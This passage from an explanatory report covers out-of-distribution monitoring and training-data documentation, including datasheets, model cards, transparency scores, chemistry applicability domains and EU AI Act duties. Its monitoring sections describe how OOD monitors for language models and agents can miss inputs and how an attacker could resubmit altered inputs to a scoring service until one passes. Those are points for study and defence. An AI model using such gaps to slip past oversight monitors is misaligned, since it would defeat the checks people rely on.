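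Each training stage has its own distribution, and a prompt can be ordinary in one and rare in another. The falconry prompt contains only common words, but if few of the instruction examples have a false premise, the model may not have learned to challenge one, and a search of the web corpus would not reveal this gap.

These later distributions are usually less well described. All ten corpora in the audit by Elazar and colleagues are pre-training collections, and developers of closed models disclose little about any stage. Reinforcement learning data is also harder to describe because the model learns from responses it generates during training. The stored problems do not include these responses, and their distribution changes as the model improves. Developers would have to save and analyse the responses to describe that distribution.

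### Monitoring prompts and agents

A monitor for a language model could use the length of exact matches, the distance to the nearest embedding or the likelihood as its OOD score. The strongest support for such scores comes from CLIP, which was nearly twice as accurate on the sketches most similar to its training data as on the least similar. But the link between similarity and accuracy changes with the training data, and the falconry prompt would look normal on all three scores. Li and colleagues found that text classifiers can fail in the same way.

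Thresholds are harder to set for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. Suppose a monitor checks each step of a 50-step task with a false exclusion rate of 5%. If its errors were independent, it would interrupt 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, of ordinary tasks. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.1% per step, and setting a threshold for that rate requires at least roughly a thousand calibration examples.

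Those examples should come from separate tasks, because steps within one task resemble each other and are not exchangeable. An agent's actions also determine its later inputs, so one mistaken command can produce an error message or a damaged file that no successful run in the calibration data contains. A threshold set on successful runs may therefore not work after a mistake.

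## Documenting what the training data cover

By the time a system goes into service, its developers may have a list of declared ranges, a count of missing combinations, a fitted boundary and a threshold. The people who buy the model, inspect it or build it into something larger usually see only the documentation. A good documentation format therefore lets an outsider tell from the document whether the training data cover a new input. For example, a road authority that has bought a traffic-sign classifier should be able to tell whether the training data cover photographs taken in snow at dusk.

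### Datasheets, labels and cards

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the best-known format. Electronic components come with a sheet that gives their operating characteristics and test results, and the researchers wanted something similar for datasets. A datasheet consists of written answers to more than fifty questions. Several of these bear on coverage:

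- What do the examples represent, and how many are there?
- Is the dataset a sample from a larger set? If so, is it representative, and how did the creators check?
- Which subpopulations does it identify, and how large is each?
- When did the creators collect the data, and does the content date from the same period?
- How did they clean and process the data, and did they keep the originals?
- Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset?

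The road authority might learn from such answers that all the photographs were taken between May and September, and could then conclude that the data contain little or no snow. But written answers rarely settle borderline cases. One of the sample datasheets by Gebru and colleagues covers Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs for face recognition research. According to the datasheet's answer about purpose, the images suit research in settings where nobody can control pose, lighting or focus. A reader can tell from this that the lighting varies, but not how dark a photograph can be before it is unlike the rest.

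Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. They oppose automating the answers because they mainly want creators to reflect on their choices. A program can compute the range of brightness in a driving dataset, but it can't explain why the team never drove in winter, so a record of coverage needs both computed measurements and explanations written by the creators.

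*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes a more quantitative format, the dataset nutrition label, which gives the distribution of each variable and of variables in combination. The combinations matter for the road authority. If 500 of 1,000 photographs show snow and 500 show dusk, anywhere from 0 to 500 could show both. A label could give the exact number if someone had recorded the weather and the light for every photograph.

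Two related formats are model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, and data cards, which Pushkarna and colleagues proposed in 2022. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), data cards serve the teams that work with a dataset. Google's data card for its Open Images collection is a shortened datasheet, so it has the same limits as a full one.

A model card describes a model's intended use, performance and limitations. For this purpose, its most useful entries are separate test results for each condition. If the classifier is right on 96% of signs in clear weather and 71% in snow, the road authority learns something about the model's scope even if the developers disclose nothing about the training photographs. But these results cover only the conditions the developers tested, and an average over all snowy photographs does not show whether a particular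 photograph is unusual.

*Croissant* (2024) specifies a format for software to read, whereas the formats described so far are written for people. It builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. The first of its four layers contains basic facts such as a dataset's name, description and version, and the others describe the files and how to turn them into records. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains that common machine-learning software can load a dataset directly from such a description.

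A Croissant file can identify a column as air temperature without listing which temperatures occur in it. But if the data are public, a program can load the column and find the lowest and highest values in seconds. Croissant therefore helps outsiders check coverage mainly by making public data easier to use.

### What developers disclose

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations each for datasheets and model cards, but dataset creators have been slower to document their data. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined the 24,065 datasets hosted in March 2023 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Only 30.9% had a dataset card with any text in it, although those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

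Hugging Face suggests five sections for a dataset card. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had something in all five, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. These percentages may overstate how much useful information the cards contain, because the researchers checked only whether each section had content. The section on biases, limitations and social impact, where a reader would look for gaps in coverage, made up 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), which drew on the 10,000 most downloaded datasets in October 2023, found that most of the cards it collected were incomplete. Both sets of data are about three years old, and the number of datasets was then doubling every 18 weeks, so current shares may differ.

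*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large commercial models on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its training data. Five cover the properties of the data: their size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has access to them, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the data. The table gives the share of points for nine of the companies.

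| Company | Acquisition of the data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Data properties had the lowest average score of any topic in the index, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero on it. AI21 Labs explained almost everything about where its data came from but did not disclose their size or composition. Even if a developer earned full marks, users could not judge from its disclosures whether a particular input is out of distribution. For example, if it reported that 2% of its text was in Finnish, a user still could not tell whether the data cover Finnish tax law.

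None of the companies, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of a published score reflects memorised answers.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. The two scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Six companies also did not submit a report, so the researchers scored them using only public information. But some of the decline is real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 came late.

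A developer can release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without releasing its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. Some models outside that group are exceptions, including a Swiss public model released with its weights, data and training code. Outsiders can search the training data of such models, as Liu and colleagues do for OLMo.

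### How chemists record a model's domain

The QSAR Model Reporting Format, used in chemistry, comes much closer to passing the test. Developers use this standard form to describe models they want regulators to accept. It follows the OECD's five principles, which call for a defined endpoint (the property that the model predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of fit and predictive power, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. Four of the form's fields concern the domain of applicability.

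The example below is for a model with five descriptors and 378 training compounds, the size that Sahigara and colleagues tested. The entries are invented, except for the leverage limit, which is 3(p + 1)/n = 18/378, or 0.048.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Description of the applicability domain | Molecular weight from 50 to 600, with a stated range for each of the other four descriptors |
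| Method used to assess the domain | Descriptor ranges and leverage |
| Software name and version for the assessment | Domain-check script, version 1.2 |
| Limits of applicability | Leverage above 0.048; no metal compounds or mixtures |

Suppose a company has a chemical with a molecular weight of 320 and a leverage of 0.06. All five descriptors lie within the ranges, but the leverage exceeds the limit, so the chemical is outside the domain. The company can determine this without asking the developers.

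To calculate the leverage of a new chemical, a user needs only the matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹ from the training data, not the compounds themselves. With five descriptors and a constant, this matrix is six by six and symmetric, so it contains just 21 different numbers. Developers who want to keep their compounds confidential can therefore still publish a boundary that anyone can apply.

A companion form, the QSAR Prediction Reporting Format, documents a single prediction for a chemical and includes an assessment of whether the chemical lies inside the model's domain. Datasheets, model cards and Croissant have no equivalent.

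Even a well-designed form can record a poor boundary. A boundary based on leverage can miss gaps within the data, and some published models have no explicit domain. But a regulator can see which entry is wrong or missing and ask for a correction. For images, the first field is the hardest to fill in, because ranges of pixel values exclude almost no images.

### What the rules require

Several laws, guidance documents and standards now deal with the documentation of training data. They differ widely in purpose and legal force.

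| Rule or standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Quality of the data, and technical documentation | Applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Public summary of the training content | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Public summary of the datasets behind generative AI systems | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
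| US Food and Drug Administration guidance on AI-enabled medical devices | Description of the data, including how well they represent the intended patients | Issued as a draft in January 2025; recommendations, not binding rules |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning | Still under development, according to a June 2026 report |

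The AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of coverage for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where people will use the system, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. Annex IV requires technical documentation that describes the data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and the labelling and cleaning methods.

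These duties call for something like a datasheet with a list of known gaps. The Act sets no numerical standard for completeness or representativeness, and the MLEAP Consortium found that the two can conflict. The technical documentation is for the authorities, not the public. Users receive separate instructions, which must include specifications for the input data where appropriate. These specifications could be the most useful entry for the road authority, because a developer could use them to publish ranges or a monitor's threshold.

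None of this applies yet. Amendments postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, must instead publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, following a template from the European Commission. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five published summaries and gave a passing grade to all except Microsoft's summary for its Phi model. In March 2026 they found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

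The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026. Later that month, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Ignoring a request can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision before August as very cooperative and treats the requests as the end of a grace period.

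These summaries mainly help copyright holders find out whether a model learned from their work. They are much less useful for judging coverage, because a list of sources does not show which questions the model can answer. California's law has a similar limitation. It requires developers to describe the sources and types of data, the approximate number of data points and the collection period, but not the inputs on which the model is reliable.

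Aviation has the most detailed concept of an operational design domain, but its main standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. A report with supporting information is planned for June 2027.

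### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that writing a datasheet always takes time and that the answers can expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. When they tried out their questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to skip questions about law and ethics if these were in a separate section. On the advice of lawyers, Gebru and colleagues replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones about what the creators had done.

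The incentives against disclosure have since become stronger. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. But they also found that IBM received all 34 points for the resources behind its model, including data and computing power, while Mistral and Midjourney received none. They conclude that much of the difference comes from the companies' own choices. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small open-source teams can publish an adequate summary of their sources, well-funded laboratories can too. But a record of coverage takes more work than such a summary, so this only partly answers the objection about cost.

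Some developers may also lack the information outsiders want. The UK's data protection regulator spent two years examining leading developers of generative models. It found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal information, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Such a developer has to audit its data before it can decide what to keep secret.

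The legal and commercial objections apply mainly to disclosing sources, and an outsider can often judge coverage without knowing them. For example, an outsider can use the 21 numbers in the chemical example, or the class averages and covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis distance, which contain no images. For ImageNet, each average combines the features of about 1,200 photographs, so it reveals little about any one of them. But the average of a class with a single example is that example's feature vector, so developers need to set a minimum group size before publishing. Nearest-neighbour methods carry a greater risk because they store a vector for every training image.

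Feature statistics also can't be used without the network that computes the features, which the developer may want to keep secret. The developer could run the check as a service that takes a user's input and returns a score and a decision. This protects the network and the data, but users have to trust the answer, and an attacker could submit altered versions of an input until one passes. Giving full access to an independent inspector instead would avoid these repeated submissions, and users who trust the inspector would mostly not have to rely on the developer's word.

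### A specimen record

The record below combines the practices described so far and is not a published standard. The classifier and all the figures are invented. The record uses the Mahalanobis distance, but the same entries would work for other scores.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Traffic-sign classifier, version 2.3, for 40 types of sign |
| Parameters and ranges | Public roads in Germany and France; light level of at least 10 lux; air temperature from −5 to 35 °C; vehicle speed up to 130 km/h |
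| Linking rule | Snow only below 3 °C |
| Training data | 60,000 photographs from 1,400 drives, March 2024 to February 2026 |
| Coverage | At least 200 photographs for every permitted pair of weather type and light level, apart from the known gaps |
| Known gaps | Snow at dusk (12 photographs); electronic signs (none) |
| Preprocessing | Crop to the sign, resize to 224 × 224 pixels, scale colour values to between 0 and 1 |
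| Feature extractor | Last hidden layer of ResNet-50, weights version 2.3, with a checksum to identify the file |
| Reference statistics | 40 class averages and one shared covariance matrix |
| OOD score | Smallest squared Mahalanobis distance to a class average |
| Calibration set | 999 photographs, one from each of 999 further drives chosen at random from trial operation |
| Threshold | 2,310, the 950th smallest calibration score, for a false exclusion rate of 5% |
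| OOD sets tested | Signs from outside Europe (71% rejected); advertisements (88%); blurred European signs (35%) |
| Effect on errors | In trial operation, the monitor rejects 30% of wrong answers and 4% of correct ones |
| Date | 1 September 2026; repeat the calibration after any change to the camera, preprocessing or network |

Suppose the road authority has a photograph of a snow-covered sign, taken at −2 °C and 40 lux, both within the declared ranges. The authority processes the photograph as described, computes its features and gets a score of 2,200, which is below the threshold, so the monitor accepts it. But the list of known gaps shows that the training data contain only 12 photographs of snow at dusk, and the score may be low because the network discards most information about snow. The list therefore gives the authority good reason, which the score alone did not, to test the classifier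 on a sample of such photographs before relying on it.

The entries for preprocessing and the feature extractor are as important as the threshold. If a new version of the network doubles every feature and halves the weights of the final layer, it gives exactly the same answers as the old version, but the stored averages and covariance no longer match its features. The scores therefore change, and the threshold of 2,310 no longer applies. A similar mismatch occurs if a user forgets to scale the colour values.

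An outsider can also check some of the entries. If the authority collects 200 independent photographs under the same conditions as the calibration set, a false exclusion rate of 5% implies about 10 rejections. The probability of 30 or more would be less than one in a million, so that result would show that the stated rate does not hold for the authority's photographs. Dario and colleagues found a discrepancy of this kind in their image-statistics monitor. The authority could not test a general assurance that the data are "diverse" in this way.

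A general-purpose language model would need a different record, because it has no declared operating conditions. Its developers could report the size, languages, subject areas and collection dates of the data for each stage of training. They could also let people search the corpus, and publish the model's accuracy on separate kinds of task along with any overlap between the tests and the training data. For the falconry question, the most useful entry would be the model's accuracy on questions with false premises.
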